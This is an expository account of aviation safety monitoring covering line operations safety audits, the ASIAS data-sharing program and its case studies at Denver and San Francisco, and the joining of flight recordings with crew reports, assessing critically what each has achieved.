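Feedback also depends on someone noticing the event. On March 12, 2022, the captain of an ATR turboprop made an unstable approach to Jabalpur, India. The aircraft first bounced more than halfway along the runway, then touched down 400 meters from the end. The first officer took control but did not go around, and the aircraft overran the runway. The captain, who had held the rank for just over four months, had floated too far along the runway on six similar approaches in the previous five days, according to *Contribution of Unstabilised Approaches to Aircraft Accidents and Incidents*. The airline's flight data monitoring was supposed to catch these events but missed all six. Even if the software had worked, it might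 have detected them too late, because some or all of the recordings could still have been on board, uncollected.

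## Observing ordinary flights from the cockpit

Surveys about unstable approaches depend on what pilots remember, and flight data recordings don't include what the crew said or saw. An observer in the cockpit can watch the crew decide whether to continue the approach or go around.

Observers also notice errors that would otherwise go unrecorded. Berman and Dismukes (2010), who studied crews at three airlines, describe a Boeing 737 first officer who forgot to put the pressurization system in flight mode. The pilots then missed the mistake during two checklists that required them to verify those settings, so they could not have reported it. The observation also suggested a cause. Only a few of the airline's 737s needed this step, so the first officer may have been following the routine for the others.

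Threats that a crew handles well are just as hard to find. If pilots expect thunderstorms, load extra fuel and fly around them, the recording shows an uneventful flight and nobody has a reason to file a report. The airline doesn't learn how often its crews face the problem or what good crews do about it.

The Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) began with Delta Air Lines asking in 1994 whether its pilots used their training in crew resource management on ordinary flights. That training covers how crews communicate, divide the work and check each other. Routine check flights couldn't answer the question because pilots tend to follow procedures more closely when an examiner is watching. Researchers from the University of Texas helped the airline observe over 450 flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), describes how the researchers later expanded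 the method to cover threats and errors.

### One coded flight

Threat and error management divides what happens on a flight into three categories:

- **A threat** comes from outside the crew, makes the flight more complex and needs the crew's attention. Bad weather is a threat, and so is a controller's mistake.
- **An error** is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended.
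- **An undesired aircraft state** is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) reprints a sample form for a Boeing 757 flight from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles. During the climb, a controller cleared the crew to 27,000 feet, but the first officer dialed in 23,000. The captain caught the mistake on a cross-check, and the observer coded it as an automation error that the crew detected, with no consequence. If the captain had missed it, the aircraft would probably have leveled off 4,000 feet too low, an undesired aircraft state.

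The crew was near Los Angeles, preparing to land on runway 25L, when a controller switched them to 24R at 8,000 feet because of a slow aircraft ahead. The observer coded this late runway change as a threat. The captain reprogrammed the flight computer, tuned the radio and briefed the new approach while the first officer flew. The controller then offered them either runway, and they kept 24R because it was already in the computer. The observer judged that the crew had managed the threat.

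A late change can easily lead to a wrong entry. In *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, Merritt and Klinect (2006) describe a crew that enters the approach for runway 26R instead of 26L and misses the mistake when cross-checking. Once the aircraft starts flying toward the wrong runway, it is in an undesired state. They advise the crew to disconnect the autopilot, fly to the correct runway by hand, and find out later what went wrong.

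The 757 crew made four other errors, and the observer recorded no response to any of them. For example, the first officer forgot to set his airspeed markers for takeoff, then skipped the checklist item that should have caught the mistake. He noticed only as the aircraft accelerated down the runway. Flight data monitoring would probably have flagged nothing on this flight, except perhaps a landing left of the centerline.

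### How an airline carries out an audit

The FAA describes the procedure in a 2006 circular that is still active. An airline doesn't need the agency's approval for an audit and doesn't have to share the results.

The airline starts by getting its pilots' union to endorse the project, and should not go ahead without that endorsement. The LOSA Collaborative, a company the method's developers set up in 2001, refuses to work for an airline that has no signed agreement with its pilots. According to *IFALPA's view on LOSA* (Arroyo-Landero, 2004), the international pilots' federation supports the audits because six of their ten defining characteristics protect pilots.

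Management and the union can each list the observers they would accept, then choose from the names on both lists. Most observers are the airline's own pilots, but outsiders typically make up 10% to 20% of the team because they notice problems that the airline's staff have stopped seeing. Observers train in a classroom for two or three days, then make one or two trial observations, which a trainer reviews with them.

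Pilots receive a letter about the audit at least a month in advance. Before each flight, the observer asks the crew for permission. If the pilots refuse, the observer finds another flight without asking why. In the cockpit, the observer takes only brief notes and speaks up only if the flight is in serious and immediate danger. Pilots often ask afterwards how they did, and the observer politely declines to answer.

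The observer then fills in the form and writes an account of the flight, leaving out names, dates and flight numbers. An analyst checks the codes against this account. Next, a round table of airline and union representatives compares the recorded errors with the airline's manuals. If an observer recorded an error for a missed callout that no manual requires, the group deletes it.

The airline chooses a few targets from the results, such as halving its unstable approaches, and tells pilots what it found and what it plans to change. At the same 2004 conference where Arroyo-Landero spoke, David Bair of Frontier Airlines said that after observing 125 flights, Frontier allowed six months to decide on its corrective actions and another six to nine months to introduce them. The actions included a policy defining a stable approach and a promise not to blame crews for going around.

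### What observers have found

The LOSA Collaborative keeps an archive of its clients' observations. Merritt and Klinect analyzed 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 19,053 threats and 13,675 errors on these flights, an average of 4.2 threats and three errors per flight. Crews managed about 90% of the threats without making a related error.

Crews did less well with their own errors. They did not detect or did not respond to about 45% of them. The share that nobody noticed must be lower, because this figure includes errors that pilots saw and chose to ignore. About a quarter of all errors led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state.

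Procedural errors, such as a missed checklist item, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the consequential ones. Errors in handling the aircraft or its automation made up a third of all errors but three-quarters of the consequential ones. An airline that only counted errors would therefore put too much effort into procedures.

The table compares this analysis with the University of Texas figures for US flights and with figures from a 2013 talk by James Klinect, who heads the LOSA Collaborative. The Flight Safety Foundation reported both. The three sets of flights probably overlap.

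| | US flights, reported 2004 | Archive, 2002–2006 | Archive, 1996–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights observed | 1,310 | 4,532 | Over 20,000 |
| Flights with at least one crew error | 64% | 80% | Nearly all |
| Flights with an undesired aircraft state | Not reported | About a third | About 35% |

Recorded errors may have increased because the mix of airlines changed or because observers began to record smaller errors. Either explanation is more likely than crews having become so much more error-prone. The share of flights with an undesired aircraft state hardly changed between the two archive analyses, so it is a better basis for comparison than the number of errors.

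The written accounts can be more useful than the totals. In Continental Airlines' audit of 2000, crews mishandled minor malfunctions that they routinely handled well in the simulator. *LOSA Data and Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Gunther, 2003) reports that the malfunctions seemed to startle them. All the pilots worked on the problem without the checklist, and nobody flew the aircraft. Simulator results alone would have suggested that the training was working.

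Manufacturers can use the observations too. Boeing studied 165 flights on its 777 and found 13 checklist errors on 11 of them. None led to an undesired aircraft state, so most would never have come to Boeing's attention without the observations. Curtis Graeber of Boeing told the 2004 conference that the company would build alerts into new aircraft designs to stop crews from forgetting important checklists or running them late.

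### Continental's audits of 1996 and 2000

Continental provided the best-known evidence that an audit can improve safety. Its 1996 audit found problems with checklists and a lack of clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach. Committees from several departments worked on solutions, and every pilot took a one-day course. The airline repeated the audit in 2000, with observers on 385 flights.

The method's developers usually quote a 70% reduction in approaches that did not meet the airline's criteria. The figure comes from a 2002 article by Don Gunther, who managed human factors training at Continental. But *Threat & Error Management for Flight Test* (Gunther, 2006) gives 70% as the reduction in checklist errors and 60% as the reduction in unstable approaches. Gunther may have mixed up the figures or used a different definition.

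His 2003 presentation qualifies the checklist result. What he called "protocol" errors fell significantly, but unintentional checklist errors did not change. Protocol errors were apparently deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory. If so, Continental reduced checklist errors by persuading its pilots to follow the procedure.

The fall in unstable approaches was probably not due to chance. If the rate in 2000 was 5%, as in the later archive, observers would have seen about 19 unstable approaches. A reduction of 60% to 70% implies that a 1996 audit of the same size would have found 48 to 64, and a drop that large would rarely happen by chance.

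It is hard to say what caused Continental's improvement, because the airline had no comparison group and much else could have changed in the four years between audits. The two audits also may not have recorded the same things. Merritt and Klinect describe the 1996 audit as the first full one based on threats and errors, but the Flight Safety Foundation says Continental conducted the first systemwide audit of that kind in 2000. The most convincing evidence of improvement is Gunther's statement that flight data confirmed the fall in unstable approaches, because flight data monitoring also covers flights without an observer.

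### How far to trust the observations

Pilots may fly more carefully with an observer sitting behind them. The method relies on anonymity to prevent this, and as of 2003 Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything observers saw on more than 2,200 flights. Pilots do not hide everything. Klinect told the Flight Safety Foundation's 2013 summit that observers saw at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49% of flights, and that some crews openly discussed breaking the rules.

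Pilots do break rules in front of observers, but they may do so less often than usual, so the rates of deliberate shortcuts are safest treated as minimums. An airline could test for this effect by comparing the unstable approach rate on observed flights with the rate in flight data from the same fleet and months. In a repeat audit, pilots who have come to trust the program may relax and let the observer see more errors, even if they are flying no worse than before.

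Results also depend on the observer. In Continental's 2000 audit, the airline's own observers logged more errors than those from the University of Texas. An airline that changed the mix of observers between audits could mistake the difference for a change in safety. The round table can delete wrongly logged errors but can't add ones the observer missed.

The FAA says observers record what happens without evaluating the crew, but the University of Texas form asks them to score crews from 1 to 4 on qualities such as leadership and monitoring. Klinect reported that crews with poor or marginal monitoring were twice as likely to mismanage errors. That link is partly circular, because the same person scores the monitoring and records the errors. On the 757 flight, for example, the observer cited the forgotten airspeed markers as a sign of poor monitoring.

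Klinect's most striking finding has a similar weakness. Flights with no intentional departures from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one such departure and 7.5 on flights with two or more. He attributed the difference to a culture of noncompliance. But observers can't know what pilots intend, so they code a callout that a crew misses four or five times as one intentional error, and some of the crews counted as noncompliant may just have been forgetful.

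Small samples are a more serious limitation than the official guidance suggests. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations per fleet, and ICAO considered 30 to 50 crews enough. If eight of 50 approaches are unstable, the measured rate is 16%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 29%. Continental observed fewer than 50 flights in two of its five fleets.

In the FAA's own example, an airline finds unstable approaches on 16% of flights, makes changes, finds 12% three years later and concludes that the changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, a gap at least that large would appear about 16% of the time even if the true rate had not changed. The airline would need nearly 600 flights in each audit for this drop to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Audits are much better at finding common problems, such as a callout that half of all crews skip.

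Larger samples cost more. The LOSA Collaborative charged about $50,000 to $100,000 per audit in 2005, three-quarters of it for checking and analyzing the data and writing the report. Observers often spend three or four hours writing up each flight, or around 1,000 hours for 300 flights. Most of the published results come from people who developed the method, sell it or ran it at their own airline, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

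Even good audit results can go unused. Klinect said airlines often hand them to departments that are busy with the latest crisis, and nothing in an audit seems urgent. He recommended that an independent board, mostly of line pilots, propose solutions directly to management.

### Learning from what goes well

The Flight Safety Foundation has since argued for applying the idea more widely. *New Architecture for Learning* (Werfelman, 2021) reports that the foundation called on the industry to study situations in which everything went right, as well as accidents and incidents. It followed with a series of papers on subjects such as how crews adapt to pressure and recover from problems (Flight Safety Foundation, 2022).

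*Learning From All Operations Conceptual Framework* (Blajev, 2022) describes an aircraft that climbs to around the highest altitude it can sustain. Turbulence or a change in the wind sets off a stall warning, and the crew descends and continues the flight. An airline could record only the warning, but Blajev also wants to know what led the crew to fly so close to the limit, such as pressure to fly efficiently, and how they recovered.

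An airline can learn the wrong lesson from a good outcome, as pilots can when they land safely from unstable approaches. The FAA warns of "false expertise", shortcuts that pilots trust but that rest on mistaken ideas about safety.

An airline needs evidence that a practice prevents or catches errors. Continental found that crews who said their actions aloud made fewer automation errors. Gunther gave the example of two pilots setting their altimeters to 29.32. If one enters 30.32 by mistake, the aircraft could level off 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, but the other pilot might prevent this by reading the number aloud. Crews who say their actions aloud may also be more careful in other ways. To test whether the habit itself reduces errors, the airline could teach it to randomly chosen crews and compare their errors in the simulator with those of other crews.

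Comparing airlines can also suggest what works. Klinect said airlines with unstable approach rates below 1% typically wanted aircraft stable by 1,500 feet and talked to pilots about approaches that weren't. Airlines with higher rates could try both measures, though the comparison doesn't prove that either one caused the low rates.

At a summit in November 2025, the Flight Safety Foundation was still urging the industry to adopt its approach. The program for its panel, *Learning From All Operations* (2025), described the approach as "practical, proven, and necessary". The case for collecting this information is strong, but "proven" goes too far without controlled comparisons showing that airlines that study successful flights become safer than those that don't.

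## Pooling safety data across the US industry

Even an airline that records all its flights may see a rare event only once or twice, which is too few to work out the cause. Suppose an event happens once in 500,000 flights, and analysts need at least five cases before they can tell what those flights had in common. A carrier with one million flights on file expects two cases. According to the Poisson distribution, its chance of having five or more is

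$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2!} + \frac{2^3}{3!} + \frac{2^4}{4!}\right) \approx 0.05$$

If five such carriers combine their data, they expect ten cases, and the chance of at least five rises to about 97%.

A carrier could collect the same ten cases alone in five times as long, but its aircraft and procedures would change in the meantime, and crews would keep running into the hazard. Pooling saves that time if the carriers share the hazard. If the hazard comes from one airline's own checklist, the other four add four million flights but no cases, so the pooled rate is a fifth of that airline's rate.

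Small operators gain the most from pooling data. Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the safety committee of the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2015 that a business operator that flies 1,000 flights a year is very busy. At that pace, an operator would wait 500 years on average to see an event that happens once in 500,000 flights.

### Who holds the data and who can use them

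ASIAS, the US data-sharing partnership, has to persuade competing airlines to share evidence of their own mistakes. Each member signs a memorandum of understanding with MITRE, not the FAA. Airlines send de-identified data to MITRE, which checks its quality and stores it. According to ASIAS, each member still owns the data it submits, and no other member can access it directly. Because the FAA does not possess the data, nobody can obtain it from the agency under the Freedom of Information Act.

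Members may use the pooled information only for safety, not for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes, and may not discuss it on social media. Like airlines' agreements with their pilots, these terms do not bind the courts.

Until 2024, an executive board had to approve every analysis. The board included the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions, so the FAA could not decide alone to search the pooled data for one airline's violations. Teams working on an approved study could see more of the raw data than other members, but had to follow nondisclosure rules.

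These promises seem to have held. An FAA analyst told the Flight Safety Foundation that members had left after mergers and bankruptcies, but never because someone misused data. NBAA reported no known security breach and no enforcement case in about a decade. Both statements come from organizations that were encouraging operators to join. However, airlines could have stopped sending data if they thought the promises had been broken, and nearly all continued.

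In 2024 ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST), which the FAA calls the U.S. Aviation Safety Team. USAST grew out of the executive board and also includes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the equivalent teams for private flying, helicopters and drones. It has one chair from industry and one from the FAA.

A suspected problem now goes to a working group for an initial evaluation. A second group decides whether to enter it in a national registry of safety issues and analyze it further. If the problem proves real, the USAST assigns it to one of the safety teams, which assesses the risk and develops a remedy. Companies have wide discretion over whether to adopt it, as the FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) acknowledges.

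The FAA uses the registry and attends the meetings, so it receives documents that the public could request. On October 28, 2026, it finalized an order that generally exempts these documents from disclosure. The order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). Like ASAP's protections, the order does not cover serious misconduct such as falsification.

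The order also protects information about whether companies have carried out the recommended improvements. This secrecy is harder to justify, because without that information outsiders can't tell whether a voluntary system gets problems fixed, though an airline may not want to admit that it rejected an improvement. The FAA may release de-identified totals, so it could publish the share of airlines that have adopted each improvement.

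### Nearly every airline has joined

Accounts differ on how many airlines were in the program at the start. According to ASIAS, seven airlines signed memoranda in 2007. *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, McCollum's article for MITRE, reports that four airlines initially agreed to share their data. Federal auditors counted 11 members when MITRE took over in 2007. The three figures may reflect different stages of joining.

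| | Airlines | Flight records |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7 | Under 1 million |
| January 2013 | 44 | Over 9 million |
| March 2020 | 45 | Over 31 million |

ASIAS has 45 member airlines, a number that has barely changed since 2013. Most of the growth since then has come from smaller operators. ASIAS reports that its more than 220 current members include 161 private, business and on-demand operators and 17 helicopter operators.

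### Studies, monitoring and benchmarks

A directed study, one of ASIAS's three main products, examines one problem in depth and tries to explain it. Ideas for studies can come from software that looks for patterns, or from InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year where airlines describe their problems to each other. Analysts then search the pooled data to find out whether a problem one airline described is widespread. Members had completed ten directed studies by August 2015, or little more than one a year.

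Studies can also follow up on a concern raised outside the program. In 2019, the year regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, ASIAS examined that aircraft's risk of runaway stabilizer trim, a fault in which the horizontal tail surface moves without the pilots commanding it.

ASIAS continuously calculates measurements of known risks. The safety teams use them to spot worsening trends and check whether remedies have worked. In 2012, for example, ASIAS developed measurements of precursors to loss of control.

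In 2010, ASIAS introduced benchmarks that let an airline compare itself with a de-identified industry norm. Suppose an airline gets six terrain warnings per 1,000 arrivals at a mountain airport. If the norm there is also six, the arrival procedure or the warning equipment is a likely cause, and retraining the airline's pilots would probably achieve little. If the norm is two, the airline should look at how its crews fly the arrival and how its aircraft are equipped.

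Members can also search processed data themselves. Charbonneau used an ASIAS dashboard to assess the risk of runway overruns at Chicago Midway and saw which runways had the problem. His own company could hardly have collected enough landings there to identify them.

An airline that matches the industry norm is not necessarily safe. Crews throughout the industry land from nearly all their unstable approaches, so an airline could match the norm while its pilots routinely ignored its rule to abandon such approaches. Benchmarks can also reveal one airline's data to another if few airlines contribute. If only two airlines fly an aircraft type, either one could subtract its own events from the total and work out its competitor's rate.

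### Terrain warnings in Northern California

ASIAS's first directed study, finished in 2008, was about equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Crews were reporting more and more warnings in Northern California that seemed wrong or overly cautious. False warnings are dangerous because a pilot who has heard many may react slowly to a real one.

A single airline could not easily have told whether its pilots, its equipment or the local routes were causing the warnings. Analysts combined several types of data to identify what triggered the warnings when aircraft were not in danger, then used the findings to locate other places in the country with frequent warnings.

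ASIAS passed the results to CAST because it does not change procedures or equipment itself. In 2009 CAST adopted three safety enhancements, its term for remedies, to reduce the risk of flying a sound aircraft into the ground. They were its first based on ASIAS information. According to McCollum, the remedies from this and other studies ranged from new airspace procedures to redesigned avionics and extra crew training.

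Agreement on a remedy came about two years after ASIAS was founded, which is quick for an industry-wide change. ASIAS's history of the program records that CAST developed and implemented the enhancements, but not how much the number of false warnings fell.

### Collision warnings at Denver

The problem at Denver was easy to find but took much longer to fix. After the airport completed work on runway 16R in 2004, aircraft approaching it and the parallel runway 16L began to receive large numbers of alerts from their collision avoidance systems. Many were resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

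Aircraft bound for the two runways sometimes flew toward each other before turning to land side by side. The collision avoidance system was not designed for the spacing controllers may use on such approaches, particularly visual ones, or for parallel approaches at high-altitude airports. Many of its alerts were unnecessary as a result, but crews couldn't safely assume that any particular alert was.

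Midair crashes of passenger jets were too rare to offer guidance. As of 2022, the last one in US airspace involving a scheduled passenger jet had happened over California in 1986, according to The Colorado Sun (2022).

ASIAS began a study of midair collision risk in 2008, and in 2010 CAST recommended that the FAA change operating practices at Denver to reduce the advisories. About nine years later, in June 2019, Denver's controllers started separating aircraft approaching the two runways by 1,000 feet vertically, in case one overshot its turn toward the runway.

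The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts* (2022) reports that after the change, advisories between converging aircraft became less common, but those on final approach increased, and the overall rate stayed about the same. This is probably because two aircraft descending to neighboring runways can't stay 1,000 feet apart vertically all the way down. If analysts had counted only the advisories that the change was meant to prevent, they would have called it a success.

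Crews were meanwhile avoiding the unwanted instructions by switching the collision avoidance system to a mode that points out nearby traffic but doesn't tell them to climb or descend. In about 17% of operations, crews selected this mode while aircraft were still converging, and about 20% of aircraft switched to it after receiving an advisory. Switching removed the crew's last automatic protection, and if they then went around and forgot to switch back, they would be without it in the climb too. The FAA worried that pilots were becoming desensitized to advisories at other airports as well.

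In 2022 ASIAS supplied analysis to a panel of FAA and industry experts assessing the collision risk. The panel's work led to an approach to runway 16R angled three degrees from the old straight-in course. The new approach puts aircraft about 320 feet to the side of the old course for each nautical mile from the point where the two courses meet, or about 3,200 feet at ten miles.

ASIAS dates the decision to 2022 and calls it the end of a decade-long effort. Pilots could not fly the new approaches until November 30, 2023, 13 years after CAST's recommendation and 19 years after the alerts began.

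The remedy still depends on pilots. A crew flying visually does not have to follow the angled course, and lining up with the runway too early makes an advisory more likely. The FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R* therefore urges crews to stay on the course. It says studies showed that the new approaches would prevent the advisories, but this was a prediction, because the FAA issued the document four weeks before the approaches opened.

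The contrast with the terrain warnings suggests that how long a fix takes depends less on the data than on what has to change and who has to change it. At Denver, the FAA had to redesign how two streams of arriving aircraft shared the airspace at a busy airport, and its first attempt did not work.

### What outside reviewers found

Congress ordered an audit of the program after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed in New York State in February 2009. Colgan had no fully working flight data monitoring program. The National Transportation Safety Board thought the airline might have benefited from other carriers' information about the aircraft, such as data on stall warnings.

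The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that ASIAS's members operated 95% of US airline flights, but the pool had flight recordings for only about 41%. Some members sent only crew reports, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One carrier captured 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few mechanics to download it all.

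MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent the industry, and it probably was for overall averages. But ASIAS had no recordings for some aircraft types that each made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year, including small turboprops such as the Beech 1900 and Saab 340. More data from large jets could not make up for the missing types. An event that happened once in 500,000 flights would occur in the busiest of these fleets about every 17 months but never appear in the pooled recordings.

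Crew reports were hard to compare because airlines classified the same kinds of event differently and often gave the location only in the text. MITRE first had to translate the reports into common categories. It treated them only as signs of possible risk, to be checked against other data.

The auditors' main criticism was that the FAA's own inspectors could not see the national trends found in the pooled data. FAA staff had only about 70 accounts with access to confidential ASIAS data. Among inspectors and analysts who knew of the program, 74% said access to national trends would improve their oversight of airlines. In 2009 the FAA promised to provide these trends by the end of 2010. It later postponed this to December 2015, and inspectors still did not have them in early 2021.

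The FAA argued that airlines had never provided the data for use in surveillance. That is a good reason to keep inspectors from seeing an individual airline's records, but a weak reason to withhold national trends. An inspector who learned that one aircraft type had frequent stall warnings across the industry could ask an airline how it trains pilots to handle them without seeing that airline's data. If only one or two airlines fly a type, the trend could reveal their individual data, so the FAA would have to combine several types or withhold the trend.

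The National Academies are partway through a ten-year study of emerging risks in air travel, requested by Congress and due to finish in 2031. The study's second report, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), concludes that safety metrics, data and methods of analysis need constant review. The report also calls on the FAA to improve how it collects and analyzes data as aviation changes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Not Suited to Transformative Changes’*. Such review matters for a program built around monitoring known risks, because its metrics can look reassuring while an unmeasured hazard gets worse.

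### How much credit ASIAS deserves

The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a paper for a regional conference, says ASIAS "has been credited with dramatically improving the safety of commercial flight". The best-known figure in ASIAS's history is an 83% fall in the US fatal accident rate, which ASIAS can't have caused because CAST reported it in autumn 2007, the season ASIAS was founded.

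Some accounts describe the 83% as a fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. Even if so, ASIAS existed for only about the last year of that period, and CAST did not adopt a remedy based on ASIAS data until 2009. MITRE's program manager credits the reduction to CAST's first ten years.

The 2013 audit gives a better idea of what ASIAS contributed in its early years. Five of the 76 safety enhancements that CAST had identified since 2007 resulted from confidential ASIAS data. That is a small share, but it leaves out the use of ASIAS to check whether other remedies were working. The audit also predates several findings, including a 2014 study of aircraft straying from their departure routes, which led to three more enhancements.

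The rate of precursors before and after each remedy would be better evidence of its effect than a count of remedies, which does not show how many accidents they prevented. Fatal accidents are now too rare to show this either. The FAA could test this well at Denver by comparing resolution advisories per 1,000 approaches to runways 16L and 16R before and after November 2023, and doing the same for the airport's other runways to account for changes in traffic or equipment. Publishing those figures would not identify any airline or crew.

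So far, there is good evidence that ASIAS finds real hazards and reasonable evidence that it leads to remedies. How much it has reduced the risk of a crash is unknown.

### The modernization of 2025 and 2026

The FAA has long wanted to use ASIAS to predict risks as well as explain them. In 2013 it planned to be able to estimate the likelihood of dangerous aircraft states by 2018. By 2021 it did not expect full predictive capabilities until 2025. In 2025, ASIAS began to develop and introduce a modernized system.

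According to the FAA's 2026 paper, the new version, ASIAS 3.0, is now in use. It was meant to fix problems with the old system, which took in new data too slowly and often lacked the context needed to explain an event. The software searches flight data and safety reports for unusual patterns, and will use risk models to flag safeguards that may be close to failing. The FAA also wants to analyze more flights that ended safely.

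Members can start with basic metrics and later analyze data within secure areas of the system. The FAA built ASIAS 3.0 alongside a platform for its own safety staff, who can query their data in plain language through an assistant called "Ask ASIP".

The paper does not report a false alarm rate or any hazard that the new system found first. Faster analysis should help with problems like the terrain warnings, where the cause was unclear. It would have helped much less at Denver, where the FAA had known for years what was wrong.

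The two platforms share AI infrastructure, which could worry airlines that joined because MITRE, rather than their regulator, would hold their data. The FAA says it has kept the founding principles, including voluntary participation, de-identification and use only for safety. But the paper does not say who holds the airlines' data on the shared infrastructure or what separates it from the FAA's internal platform. Airlines need clear answers to both questions, because the old protection against public records requests depended on the FAA not having the data.

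## Combining flight data with crew reports

Flight recordings show what happened and how often, and crew reports can explain why. An airline can use each source to decide what to look for in the other, and so find accident precursors it would have missed using either one alone.

### From a report to the recordings

In 2017 a crew took off from runway 01L at San Francisco using performance figures for runway 10L. The runway was 4,220 feet shorter than the figures assumed. The crew had chosen a small flap setting and the lowest of three thrust settings, which is common on long runways because it reduces engine wear. The aircraft lifted off with 400 feet of runway left, less than two seconds' travel at 150 knots. The crew realized the mistake and filed an ASAP report, according to the FAA's *Risk of Runway Number Transposition* (2018).

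Limits on speed or flap setting would not have caught this. The crew raised the nose at the standard speed, and the settings would have been suitable for 10L. An analyst who starts from such a report can search for similar flights as follows:

1. Work out what trace the event must have left. The recording may not include the runway the crew had in mind, but it does show where the aircraft lifted off.
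2. Turn that trace into an event definition, such as less than 1,000 feet of runway remaining at liftoff.
3. Test the definition on the reported flight and on ordinary takeoffs.
4. Search past flights. This doesn't require names, so the search can include recordings the airline has already de-identified.
5. Look for what the flagged flights have in common, and check whether other crew reports explain them.

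The airline found earlier, milder cases in its flight data. It locked the data for runways 10L and 10R out of its performance software, along with the smallest flap settings for San Francisco, and added a caution for crews. The lockouts are probably the best part of the remedy because they don't depend on a busy pilot noticing a mistake.

ASIAS analysts then searched the national data and found 25 more takeoffs by several operators at San Francisco with less than 1,000 feet of runway remaining. Swapped runway numbers probably caused some of these too, but the analysts could not establish the cause directly from the data. In September 2018, the FAA warned the industry through a Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO), which recommends action but does not require it. The alert included the crew's account of feeling pressure to keep their place in the takeoff queue, a detail only they could have supplied.

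### From the recordings to the reports

An analyst can also start from a cluster of events in the flight data. After confirming that the events are real, the analyst looks for what sets those flights apart, such as the airport, the weather or the airline's procedure. The analyst then reads crew reports about similar events, or asks the gatekeeper to call the crews while their names are still recoverable. The analyst can then test the crews' explanation. If crews blame late runway changes, for example, the events should be more common on flights that had one.

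Work on takeoff flaps combined the two sources this way. Flaps give the wing more lift at low speed, so an aircraft that tries to take off without extending them may fail to climb. CAST learned of such attempts from ASIAS and from airlines' presentations at InfoShare. An ASIAS study confirmed several cases of aircraft lining up for takeoff with their flaps retracted. The FAA's *Part 121 Operators Flap Misconfiguration Events* (2014) reported that flap errors on takeoff were rare. In about half of the events during the takeoff roll, the crew rejected the takeoff, and in the others they continued while the flaps were still moving.

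The alert urged crews to follow their checklists, but did not explain why they were failing to set the flaps. A CAST team looked for the reason by comparing event rates in flight data with each airline's procedures. Airlines that set the flaps after starting to taxi were about four times as likely to have an attempted flaps-up takeoff, according to CAST's summary, *SE227*. The risk also rose in winter and on flights running more than an hour late. In their reports, pilots mainly blamed distraction and workload, according to CAST's *Procedures for Takeoff Configuration* (2022). Together, these findings suggest that crews who postpone setting the flaps have to remember to do it when they are likely to be interrupted. The procedure may not account for the entire fourfold difference, because the airlines could also differ in their aircraft, routes and climate.

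CAST's *Takeoff Misconfiguration Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2018) also used the reports to find out what had stopped crews from taking off in a misconfigured aircraft. The cockpit's configuration warning was the most common answer, followed by the crew's own checks and scanning. That ranking probably understates the value of the early checks, because a crew that hears an alarm on the runway has much more reason to file a report than one that spots retracted flaps at the gate.

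CAST approved three remedies in October 2016. It asked airlines to set flaps before taxiing where possible, and manufacturers to design new aircraft so that crews notice errors earlier. It also asked both to keep the warning system reliable. Manufacturers said they could not feasibly change their advice on keeping flaps retracted during de-icing or on slush. CAST had closed all four actions under the first remedy by April 2022, but its record does not show whether attempts to take off with flaps up became less common.

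### Joining the records of one flight

Analysts could learn a lot about the flap problem by searching each source separately, but other problems require several records of the same flight. One such problem involves the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft to the runway with radio beams that an autopilot can follow. Another aircraft near the transmitter can distort these beams.

One crew approaching Chicago O'Hare saw the glideslope needle, which shows whether the aircraft is above or below the correct path, swing from one end of its scale to the other. The aircraft pitched down and lost 100 feet before the pilot disconnected the autopilot. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a large cargo aircraft waiting to take off had probably disrupted the signal. A flight recording would include the needle and the descent, but not the cargo aircraft. An analyst would need surface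 radar data from the airport to find it. US controllers protect the signal only when the cloud ceiling is below 800 feet or visibility is under two miles, so a weather report would help to show whether they had to do so.

In 2015, ASIAS members agreed to "flight-level fusion", the joining of records such as flight data and crew reports flight by flight. ASIAS says its study of ILS abnormalities, completed in 2021, was possible only with fused data. It does not specify which records the study used or how many events it found.

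ASIAS links the FAA's alert *Air Traffic Control (ATC) Notification and Pilot Awareness* (2021) to this work, but the alert does not mention ASIAS. It describes an automatic landing in 2018 during which a departing aircraft apparently disturbed the beam guiding the landing aircraft. The landing aircraft drifted left, and the crew started a go-around at 50 to 70 feet but touched down in the grass. The alert encourages crews to tell controllers when they plan an automatic landing, so that controllers can warn them if the beam is unprotected.

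Signal interference can occur even when a crew has warned controllers. In September 2025, a taxiing aircraft disturbed the signal guiding a Boeing 767 freighter on approach to Sydney, and the autopilot pitched the nose down. The crew had told controllers they were practising an automatic landing, according to *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026), a report by the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator.

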